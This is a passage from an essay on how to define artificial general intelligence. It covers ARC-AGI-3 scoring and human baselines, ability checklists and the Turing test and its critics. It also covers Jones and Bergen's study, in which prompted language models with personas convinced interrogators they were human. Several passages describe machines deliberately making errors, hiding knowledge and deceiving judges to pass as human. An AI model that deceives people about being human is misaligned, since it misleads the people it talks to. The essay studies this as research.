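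His older worry about skill gained from training data is harder to dismiss. ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3, when working on the earlier ARC puzzles, used the benchmark's own number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) although nobody had told it the code. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises a similar doubt about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 even did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

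None of this proves that any company trained a model on the test's own games. But Chollet's definition divides by everything a system knew and experienced beforehand, and outsiders don't know what the companies put into training. The move counts measure how much experience Astra needed within each game, but not how much it already had with similar games.

Another reason ARC Prize gives for not calling Astra an AGI is that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It does not object to the way Astra plays. Astra invented a compressed algebraic shorthand to keep track of objects and plan its moves. People in the testing centre probably did not play this way, but ARC Prize reports the shorthand as one of the more impressive findings. ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses humans only as a standard for performance, apart from the inborn knowledge that the games rely on.

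### Which humans?

Definitions that use humans as the measure need a fixed standard, but measured human performance varies a good deal. ARC Prize Foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the environments. In July, OpenAI put the average human tester at 48 per cent. The figures are compatible because they refer to different people and count different things.

To get the 100 per cent figure, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and gave each game to ten of them. It accepted a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level at the first attempt, and it revised or dropped the rest. Six or more players succeeded at many of the games. "Humans can solve 100 per cent" therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person can finish them all.

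OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the 48 per cent as an estimate from the foundation's records of play. The figure is the squared efficiency score. Someone who finished every level but took about 44 per cent more moves than the baseline would score 48 per cent, and so might someone who matched the baseline in half the games and gave up early in the rest. OpenAI does not say which pattern was more common.

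| Whom the figure describes | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the ten people who tried each game | Games finished | 100% of games |
| An upper-median player among those who finished a level | Moves on that level | The baseline that earns full credit |
| The average tester, by OpenAI's estimate | Efficiency score | 48% |

OpenAI had a motive for publishing its estimate. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had just scored 13.3 per cent on the public games, and 38.3 per cent when allowed to keep its reasoning, which looks more respectable next to 48 per cent than next to 100. The estimate is still useful because it is on the same scale the foundation applies to machines. Astra's 62.7 per cent was already better than the average tester's score on that scale, assuming testers did no better on the harder private games than on the public ones.

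Even the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 has changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch in March that machines had to match the second-best of ten players. By the April revision of the foundation's paper, they had to match the upper-median player among those who finished, which is usually easier. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.25 to 0.50 per cent between the two versions, and it moved from third to first among the four models. The revision also changed other scoring rules, so the new baseline may not fully explain these changes.

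On an internet forum, the user momom2 called the contrast between human and machine scores "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it yields the desired result. This is too harsh on the benchmark itself, because a test of whether machines can learn what people can learn has to use tasks people can learn, and the foundation published its rules. But the criticism is fair when applied to the slogan that humans score 100 per cent and machines less than 1, because the human figure is the share of games that somebody finished, while the machine figure is an efficiency score.

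### Ten abilities from human psychology

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors set a different human standard. They say that an AGI must match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of cognitive abilities. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over a century by studying which test results go together. People who do well on one vocabulary test, for example, tend to do well on others, so psychologists infer a common ability behind them.

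Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten abilities a weight of 10 per cent, and a system with the full 100 per cent is an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, both of which the company has since replaced:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Solving new problems on the spot | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
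| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score rose from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5 in about two years, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. GPT-5 could use what it had learned in training and the information it was given, but it did not retain what it learned from its conversations, whereas a new office worker does so within a week.

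*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds an advantage in borrowing the list from psychologists. Because they drew it up in advance, a developer can't pass by picking the tasks that suit a particular model. The paper also points out that breadth here means coverage of ten areas, and that the definition does not require success in conditions unlike those of training. Only one of the ten abilities, solving new problems on the spot, comes close to what Chollet means by intelligence. A system could do poorly at it and still get up to 90 points from the other nine.

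The equal weights have drawn criticism as well. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90 per cent for speed, which earns it nine points, and zero for long-term storage. Reynolds asks whether a system that can't retain anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent. The scores are combined in a simple average, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, so a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero in one area. Psychologists can say which abilities go together in people, but their theory doesn't cover how much each should count when judging a machine.

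The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues comes closer to requiring human likeness than its opening statement suggests. They want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, and they distrust broad tasks that a machine might solve by "compensatory strategies". Suppose a machine with no lasting memory of its own keeps excellent files, consults them instantly, and does every job as well as a person who remembers. Its results are human-level. Requiring the memory as well means requiring the same faculties as people, which is one of the kinds of resemblance that Pei Wang distinguished.

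A ten-part list drawn from typical people also gives odd results when applied to individuals. An adult deaf from birth would lose most of the ten points for hearing, which include recognising speech and keeping a musical beat, and so could never score 100 per cent. Yet nobody concludes that deaf people lack general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that their list describes what well-educated adults frequently have, and that they never meant it as a test for individuals. But if a person can lack one of the ten abilities and still be generally intelligent, it is hard to see why a machine could not.

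According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They say they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its limbs or senses. That aim is reasonable, but it could also justify leaving out hearing and reaction time.

### Results, whatever the process

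*Levels of AGI*, published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, avoids this difficulty by ignoring how a system gets its results. The first of its six principles is to focus on capabilities, not processes, so Morris and colleagues say a system could be an AGI without thinking or understanding as humans do, and without being conscious. They use humans only as a yardstick, grading systems by how many people they outperform across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI would do at least as well as the median skilled adult at most of these tasks, an "expert" one would reach the 90th percentile, and a "superhuman" one would outperform everybody.

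The *Nature* comment makes a similar argument but reaches a bolder conclusion. Its four authors, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, work at the University of California, San Diego, in fields from philosophy to computer science. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but think we don't need one, because we recognise clear cases. They call humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence", as quoted by Daily Nous, and say a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic.

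What matters between these extremes is breadth and depth. Erika Johnson, who writes for the university, explains that breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. Chen and colleagues also list four things that general intelligence does not require:

- **Perfection.** Even experts have gaps in their knowledge and make mistakes.
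- **Universality.** No person can do every cognitive task, and other species can do things that people can't. An octopus controls eight arms independently.
- **Similarity to humans.** The human brain is only one way of building a mind.
- **Superintelligence.** A system can be general without exceeding human abilities.

Chen and colleagues deny that general intelligence must be human-like. They argue that we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so to be consistent we should treat machines the same way. They arrange the evidence in tiers, from ordinary conversation through doctoral-level problem solving to revolutionary discoveries. They hold that current language models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third.

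Their case depends on how much clear examples can settle. A calculator and a person differ in so many ways that comparing them does not show which differences matter for general intelligence. Someone who thinks general intelligence requires a body can accept both examples, because a person has a body and a calculator lacks one in the relevant sense.

Chen and colleagues argue that requiring an intelligent system to have a body "reflects an anthropocentric bias". They say people would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. They also mention Stephen Hawking, whose disability did not make him less intelligent.

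Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who responded on Daily Nous, found something "shifty" in the argument. Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, so they can't call it a bias when somebody else applies that standard. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body, and the alien on the radio can't do them. By that definition, the alien may be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

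They have a partial answer, because their definition covers only "almost all" tasks, and only "cognitive" ones. Controlling a body may be one of the exceptions, or it may not be cognitive. But then they need to explain what counts as cognitive, and the accusation of bias doesn't explain that. The line is hard to draw. Packing a suitcase, for example, takes hands, but also a sense of how shapes fit together and a plan for what to put in first.

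Story's objection is best understood as a warning about the word "anthropocentric". Someone who asks an AGI to pack a suitcase because people can is using humans to choose the task, and a machine with six tentacles could pass. The test would require human likeness only if it insisted on two hands. Will Conner made a related point in the same discussion. He understands the case for a body as resting on the need to act in an environment and adapt to the results. Many people who find this convincing would call some molluscs intelligent, so they don't seem to require a human body. They could be wrong, but the examples of the alien and Hawking don't refute them, since both receive and respond to information from their surroundings.

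### Against a single scale

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. They describe the opposite view, that nobody has it, as coherent and philosophically interesting, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Some researchers hold a version of that view. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, denies that general intelligence exists, whether natural or artificial, partly because abilities trade off against one another. Young children, for example, explore more freely than adults but are worse at getting things done. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to us only because we rarely think of the problems we can't solve.

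LeCun's argument works if general intelligence means being able to solve every possible problem, which people plainly can't do. But Chen and colleagues have already dropped that requirement, and most people use "general" more modestly, as in "general practitioner", which doesn't mean a doctor who treats every disease.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and counts it as more general the wider the range of goals and environments. This resembles Legg and Hutter's definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that anyone can combine performance across goals and environments into one number without making arbitrary choices. For any formula that scores a system, another that is about equally plausible will give a very different score. They think a human standard makes the problem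 worse. Apes presumably have some general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes shouldn't be the standard. People learn languages easily and are poor at abstract logic, so a test based on the human pattern will favour whatever our species happens to do well.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish *familiar* from *strange* intelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it works by the same mechanisms. Dogs are more familiar to us than octopuses, and AI is the strangest intelligence we have met. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer these openly human-centred terms to a numerical scale whose human origin is hidden. Because familiarity describes a system's relation to us, a less familiar system isn't necessarily less intelligent.

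This affects how to interpret mistakes. Image-recognition programs can misidentify photographs that researchers have altered too slightly for people to notice. Critics took this as proof that the programs understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on later experiments, which found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Humans have blind spots too, and we don't treat optical illusions as evidence that we lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, if Toby Walsh finds a trivial thing that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, that failure alone is weak evidence about how general Astra is. A high IQ score would be equally weak evidence in its favour.

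The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, uses "strict AGI" to mean a system that behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Language models already surpass people in some respects and fall short in others, so to become strict AGIs they would have to get worse at the things they do better than people, as well as improve elsewhere. Few developers would want to make a product read more slowly to match a person. Schneider concludes that machines could exceed us without ever passing through a human-like stage, and that people who wait for that stage as a warning may miss what is happening.

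Even a list of separate scores requires choosing what to score. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that definitions of AGI contain judgements about what is worth doing, and that engineers often present these judgements as technical. Hendrycks and colleagues give hearing the same weight as reasoning, and OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work. Neither choice follows from facts about minds alone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more people to have a say in such choices.

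Systems can still be compared without a single scale. If one system does at least as well as another at every task anybody cares about, and better at some, it is more capable however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. Mixed cases are harder to judge, such as a machine that plans a drug trial brilliantly but miscounts the chairs in a photograph. It is above human level at planning trials and below it at counting chairs. Whether it is "human-level" overall depends on what someone needs it to do, so a hospital that needs trials planned and a warehouse that needs chairs counted could reasonably give different answers.

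## What the Turing test does and does not test

In the Turing test, which is much older than the term AGI, a judge converses by text with a human and a machine and must say which is which. The mathematician Alan Turing, who devised the test, did not offer it as a definition of intelligence, and he recognized that a machine might think in a very different way from a human. People often treat it as a definition anyway, so that a machine is intelligent if it can pass for human and unintelligent if it can't. That definition would support the claim that AGI must be human-like, because it would exclude any machine that did not resemble us.

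### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) started with the question "Can machines think?" and replaced it with one about a game. He argued that if the answer to the original question depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd.

1. A man, a woman and an interrogator take part. The interrogator sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y.
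2. The interrogator questions them both. They type their answers, so that their voices give nothing away.
3. The man tries to pass for the woman. If the interrogator asks about his hair, he might invent a hairstyle. The woman tries to help the interrogator, but it does her no good to protest that she is the real woman, because the man can write the same thing.
4. The interrogator decides which of them is the woman.
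5. A machine then takes the man's place.

Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when the machine played as when the man did. If men fooled the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine that also did so in 30 would have done equally well, despite losing most of its games. Later in the paper he describes a version in which the machine competes against a man. Most researchers since then have simply told the judge to find the human.

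Typed answers also separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample exchange, a player declines to write a sonnet, solves a small chess problem and takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764. The player's answer, 105,621, is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the mistake, but he later explains that a machine playing the game would make deliberate errors in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

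Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Many people have since treated these figures as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that they belong to a forecast about the year 2000 and not to the criterion itself.

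### What passing and failing would prove

Turing then raised an objection to his own proposal. Machines might do "something which ought to be described as thinking", but in a way quite unlike ours. He called the objection "a very strong one", but replied that if somebody nevertheless built a machine that played the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection". Nobody would conclude that a man who failed to pass for a machine could not think. Turing had just noted that such a man would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once.

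His reply covers only machines that pass. He treats passing as a *sufficient* condition for thinking, but not a *necessary* one. If he is right, a machine that plays the game well can think, but one that plays badly may or may not be able to. Similarly, a valid British passport is enough to show that somebody is British, but plenty of British people have never had one.

Turing's paper supports a version of the evidence claim, that resemblance to humans is a reason to credit a machine with thought, but it does not argue that a lack of resemblance is a reason to deny that a machine thinks. Turing does say that his new question replaces the question of whether machines can think, which seems to imply that a machine that loses the game does not think. But he called it a strong objection that a machine might think in its own way and lose, and he would have had no reason to do so if losing meant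 not thinking. He also conceded that his criterion would be unsatisfactory if digital computers turned out to be unable to do well in the game.

### A test for seagulls

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French accepted that any machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but argued that the test was of little use. He made his case with a parable about a Nordic island where the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls.

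Two philosophers on the island try to define flight. Moving through the air is not enough, because a thrown pebble does that. Staying aloft is not enough either, because clouds and balloons do. Penguins have wings and feathers but can't fly. The philosophers give up on a definition and adopt a test based on the seagull, the one example they are sure of. They will watch a real seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens and try any experiment they like. If they can never tell which is which, the machine can fly.

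The Seagull Test correctly excludes pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, and perhaps seagulls from other islands. The philosophers reply that they wanted only a sufficient condition for flight, and they tell disappointed inventors that "failing the Test proves nothing". French accepts this defence but observes that their test is for flight as practised by a Nordic seagull. By analogy, the Turing test is a test for intelligence as practised by a human.

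He adds that the Turing test does not measure degrees of intelligence. Most people would say that a dog is more intelligent than a spider and less intelligent than an eight-year-old child. But the dog and the spider both fail the test, so it could not show a researcher whether a machine had progressed from a spider's level of intelligence to a dog's.

### Questions that need a human life

The parable depends on the Turing test being that strict, but a conversation about chess or poetry does not seem to favour humans the way radar favours seagulls. French answered with what he called *subcognitive* questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people build over a lifetime. He let the interrogator put these questions to a sample of people beforehand, then pick as human the player whose answers were closer to their average.

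His first kind of question uses timing. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". An interrogator could measure many such differences in people and look for the same pattern in the two players. A machine would have to reproduce how strongly every concept brings every other to mind. For example, people link the steps in baking a cake in the order they do them.

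If critics complain that reaction times have nothing to do with intelligence, the interrogator can ask for opinions on invented words instead. People find "Flugblogs" an awful name for a new breakfast cereal because it brings to mind "flub", "ugly" and "blob". "Flugly" starts with the same syllable, but it sounds rather sweet as a name a child might give a teddy bear, because "snugly" and "cuddly" offset "ugly". It would still be a bad name for a glamorous film star. A machine cannot look these words up, and nobody could program all the answers in advance, because the interrogator can always invent more words.

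Subcognitive questions can also use ordinary words. French suggests asking players to rate dry leaves as hiding places, or grand pianos as wheelbarrows. No dictionary mentions hiding in its entry for leaves, but most people who have jumped into a pile of them will understand how someone could hide there. He concludes that banning subcognitive questions would not repair the test, because no clear line separates them from the questions about analogies and categories that any test of intelligence should include.

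Physical differences can affect the result of a Turing test even though the answers are typed. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience bicycles, long trousers and crowded corridors quite differently, so its associations would differ too, and the right questions would expose it. Yet few people would say that the position of the eyes has much to do with intelligence. French calls the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" for any machine that does not duplicate a human in body, behaviour and social life.

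French thought that any intelligence needs a network of such associations to see that two different situations are alike, though it need not be the human network.

He held that only a machine that had experienced the world as we do could answer such questions as we do. Turney (2002), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body could do so with a simple algorithm that used statistics from a large collection of text. Today's language models learn from far more text, written by people who have fallen off bicycles and hidden in leaves, so they can pick up many human associations from it. This weakens the claim that a machine needs a human life to pass. The parable still holds, because a machine that had learned from something other than human writing would still fail, even though it might be just as intelligent.

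### Aircraft and con artists

French objected to the test as a measure, while Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), objected to it as a research goal and urged fellow AI researchers to move it "from the textbooks to the history books". Their main argument also concerns flight, but focuses on how people learned to build aircraft.

For centuries, would-be aviators copied birds, attaching beaks and building wings that flapped. This made sense while nobody knew how birds flew, since any feature of a bird might be essential. Progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds. The Wright brothers treated power, lift, stability and control as separate problems and solved them one at a time, using devices no bird has, such as box kites and catapults. Experiments with artificial wings led to the idea of the aerofoil, the shape that produces lift, and only then could people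 recognise one in a gull's wing. Aircraft can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but they cannot land on a branch, so they would fail a Turing test for flight that required them to be indistinguishable from birds.

Hayes and Ford expected a useful AI program to be much better than people at some things and strangely poor at others, and to fail the Turing test on both counts. An engineer could disguise its talents, which they compared to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They also objected that a program would have to pass by working out how humans talk, hiding its abilities and defending itself against suspicion, rather than by thinking like a human. This would make it "an artificial con artist". In an annual contest based on the test, the winning program had sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and corrected it at human speed. Some judges in the contest mistook a woman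 for a machine because she wrote long, well-informed paragraphs.

The comparison with aircraft is a strong reply to the view that a machine must work like a human to do what humans do. It has had mixed success as a prediction about engineering. Hayes and Ford thought that conversation might always be beyond computers. Developers achieved it by training programs to predict what people would write. This is closer to imitating humans than Hayes and Ford recommended, although the programs imitate human writing and not the human brain.

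The comparison with flight is also limited, because it helps most where people already agree on what counts as success. Anyone can see whether an aeroplane stays up, and aerodynamics explains why. Turing turned to imitation because people did not agree on what counts as thinking, and they still don't.

### The case for keeping the test

SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025) defends Turing for replacing a question he found too vague and metaphysical with one that people could investigate. It also argues that critics of his test have not yet offered a generally accepted alternative.

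A conversation also has an advantage over a fixed list of problems because the interrogator can ask follow-up questions. Turing compared his game to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands something or has only memorised it. In his example, a student has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks why not a winter's day, and the student answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the student has to explain that people mean a typical winter's day. It is hard to see how someone who had only memorised the sonnet could keep answering such questions, although one objection is that a large enough table of stored replies might also pass.

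The charge about con artists is not decisive either, because deceiving an alert stranger on any subject that comes up takes knowledge of what people know, what they get wrong and how they feel about it. A machine that could do this for long enough would have shown considerable ability. This defence works only if the interrogator is alert and has enough time, and until recently nobody could check how well real interrogators would do against a capable machine.

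### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran the best-known modern version of the Turing test. They first reported the result in a preprint, Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The peer-reviewed version, Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, was published in May 2026 and includes a longer replication.

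They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants in research. Each person played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human whom the interrogator had to find. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a human and an AI system for up to five minutes. The software delayed the system's messages slightly so that instant replies would not expose it. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, half of them with eight messages or fewer.

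The systems were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Jones and Bergen told every language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also told the model to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took the system for the human.

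| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | **73%** |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | **56%** |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | **38%** |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | **36%** |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | **23%** |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | **21%** |

Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if interrogators did no better than chance, which would give it a win rate of about 50 per cent. Both models passed with the persona. Turing's criterion compares the machine's success with how often a man fools an interrogator in the original game, which Jones and Bergen did not measure. If men usually win less than half the time, 50 per cent is a stricter standard than his. His forecast for the end of the century, that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time, was easier still to meet. Even without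 the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games, so interrogators were right in 64 per cent.

A perfect imitation of a human should win half its games, because the interrogator would have no basis for choosing between the players. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent, which means that interrogators noticed some difference between the players but drew the wrong conclusion from it, because GPT-4.5 fit their idea of a human better than the actual humans did.

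The researchers repeated the five-minute experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that with the persona GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent, against 17 per cent for ELIZA. Even with three times as long, then, ordinary interrogators could not reliably tell these two models from people. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed a three-party test in Finnish, although only 36 people completed that experiment.

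Jones and Bergen's results are more informative than earlier ones because their interrogators could compare the machine with a real person on the other half of the screen. *Who are you?* describes an earlier game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a single partner and guessed whether it was a person or a bot. They were right 68 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent of the time when the partner was a bot. Players could compare their partner only with a general idea of how people write.

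### Why the model needed a persona

GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of its games without the persona instructions and 73 per cent with them. The instructions described what sort of person it should be, but did not improve its reasoning or teach it mathematics. If the test measured only intelligence, a change of manner should not have doubled the score.

Without the persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Both language models can write a computer program or explain a poem, which ELIZA cannot do, so the interrogators were not responding to this difference in ability.

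The interrogators' methods help to explain this. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about such things as opinions, feelings and humour in half. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators mostly cited style and the flow of the conversation as reasons for their verdicts. Ignorance also made a player seem human, and verdicts were unusually accurate when the interrogator had noticed that a player did not know something "that any AI should know". To win, a machine has to conceal its knowledge, just as Turing's machine had to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

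One might reply that an intelligent machine should work out for itself how to seem human. On this view, GPT-4.5 lacked something that the researchers supplied, and the system that passed was the model together with the researchers, who had tried seven models and five sets of instructions before choosing. Bergen similarly says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take" to do so.

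This criticism of the model is fair but limited. A system that needs instructions on how to play a part may still play it very well, and these instructions did not include answers to the interrogators' questions. Without them, GPT-4.5 lacked insight into how people behave in casual chats with strangers. A system could be poor at this and still be excellent at most other things. Bergen himself now thinks that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

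### Whether the judges could have done better

Hayes and Ford had also warned that when a machine passes the Turing test, the result does not show whether the machine is a convincing imitation or the interrogator failed to ask the right questions. Psychologists learn not to design experiments that succeed by finding nothing, because a better search might have found something.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities. The researchers collected answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony and misunderstanding. They then showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers, one by a human and one by a model, and asked them to pick out either the human's or the machine's. Some GPT models did the same task. The researchers also trained a simple statistical program to sort the answers by measurable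 features such as length, punctuation and typing errors.

The human judges did better than chance, but found GPT-5's answers much harder to recognise than GPT-4's. The statistical program still sorted human answers from GPT-5's with about 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-4's. GPT-5 was also a far better judge than the people. It identified its own answers partly by their denser punctuation and human answers partly by their typing errors, evidence that most people missed.

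These were single written answers, so the result does not show that GPT-5 or any other judge would do as well in a live conversation, where a model can adopt a persona and make typing errors on purpose. But it does show that whether a machine is indistinguishable from a human depends on who is judging. Typing errors and punctuation also have little to do with intelligence, so a judge who could identify every machine by them would make the test harder to pass without making it a better test of thought.

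### An honest extraterrestrial

Suppose an intelligent extraterrestrial has come to Earth in a ship it designed and has learned English from our broadcasts. It agrees to take the machine's place in Jones and Bergen's game, but it refuses to lie. The interrogator starts with small talk, asking both players about their weekend. The human says they went to a barbecue. The extraterrestrial says that its species has no weekends and that it has spent two days repairing a heat shield. When the interrogator asks whether it is human, it says no.

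If interrogators believe the extraterrestrial, its win rate is zero, well below ELIZA's 23 per cent, though nobody who read both sets of conversations would think ELIZA more intelligent. The interrogators have correctly identified the human, which was their task.

Now suppose the machine becomes willing to lie. It studies how students write to one another, pretends to be a shy one, and wins half its games. Its ability to design a spaceship hasn't changed, so the improvement comes from its willingness to deceive and its research into students. A better-prepared interrogator might still catch it with French's questions, despite its efforts to pass. It never had a teddy bear, for example, and may see nothing sweet in "Flugly" as a name for one. A player can fail because it is honest, because it doesn't know enough about human life, or because it isn't intelligent, and the interrogator's verdict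 is the same in each case.

The honest extraterrestrial would do much better on what SelfAwarePatterns describes as Turing's revised question, which is whether a machine can convince most of us that it can think. The extraterrestrial could probably do that in a few minutes by explaining how its heat shield works and answering whatever the interrogator asked next. French was right that its answers would keep revealing that it was not human, but this would no longer count against it.

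Such a test would no longer need a human player for comparison, so judges would have to rely on their own sense of what thinking looks like. That sense is not very reliable. People have credited even ELIZA with human qualities, a tendency so common that researchers named it the ELIZA effect.

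## Whether a general intelligence must think as humans do

Turing's oral examination should catch a student who has only memorised a sonnet, because the examiner keeps asking questions about it. But a machine might have memorised answers to the whole examination, including every follow-up question. Philosophers have used this possibility to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on how good they are. If they are right, one could go further and insist that a system must produce its answers as people do.

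### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour-long typed conversation without thinking. A clever, well-funded team of programmers would prepare it as follows.

1. They list everything the judge could type as an opening remark. The list is finite, because a keyboard has a limited number of keys and nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour.
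2. Under each remark they write one sensible reply. To keep the replies consistent, they imagine how a particular person would answer, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
3. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, write a sensible reply to each of those, and carry on until the hour runs out.
4. During the test, the machine finds the judge's remark in the list, prints the reply stored beneath it and waits for the next remark.

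In a later chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block renamed the aunt Bubbles and wrote that if the judge asks the machine to explain general relativity, it might print "Ask my nephew, he's the professor."

The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of its programmers thought of the pun beforehand for exactly that point in the conversation. Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone watching one of the boards would take him for a brilliant player until they learned how he did it.

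Nobody could build the full table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a conversation of only 100 words could go in 10,000^100 ways, or 10^400. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^200 made sense, there would still be 10^200 to store. For an hour's conversation, Block estimates 10^1500 strings, based on 100 sentences of 20 words each.

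Block's table is too big for our universe, but its size does not save the definition he was attacking, which equates intelligence with the ability to reply sensibly to anything. If that definition were correct, an unintelligent machine with this ability would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, and could not exist under any laws of physics. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute a definition, and Block's table is one because its description contains no contradiction.

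The table's size does matter to what we should conclude about a real machine that converses well. Since a table that large cannot exist, the machine must be using a more compact method. Block accepts that performance is evidence of what goes on inside, and his argument shows only that intelligence does not consist of performance.

The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially. The definition could therefore also require a system to reply sensibly without needing exponentially more resources as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this requirement concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine.

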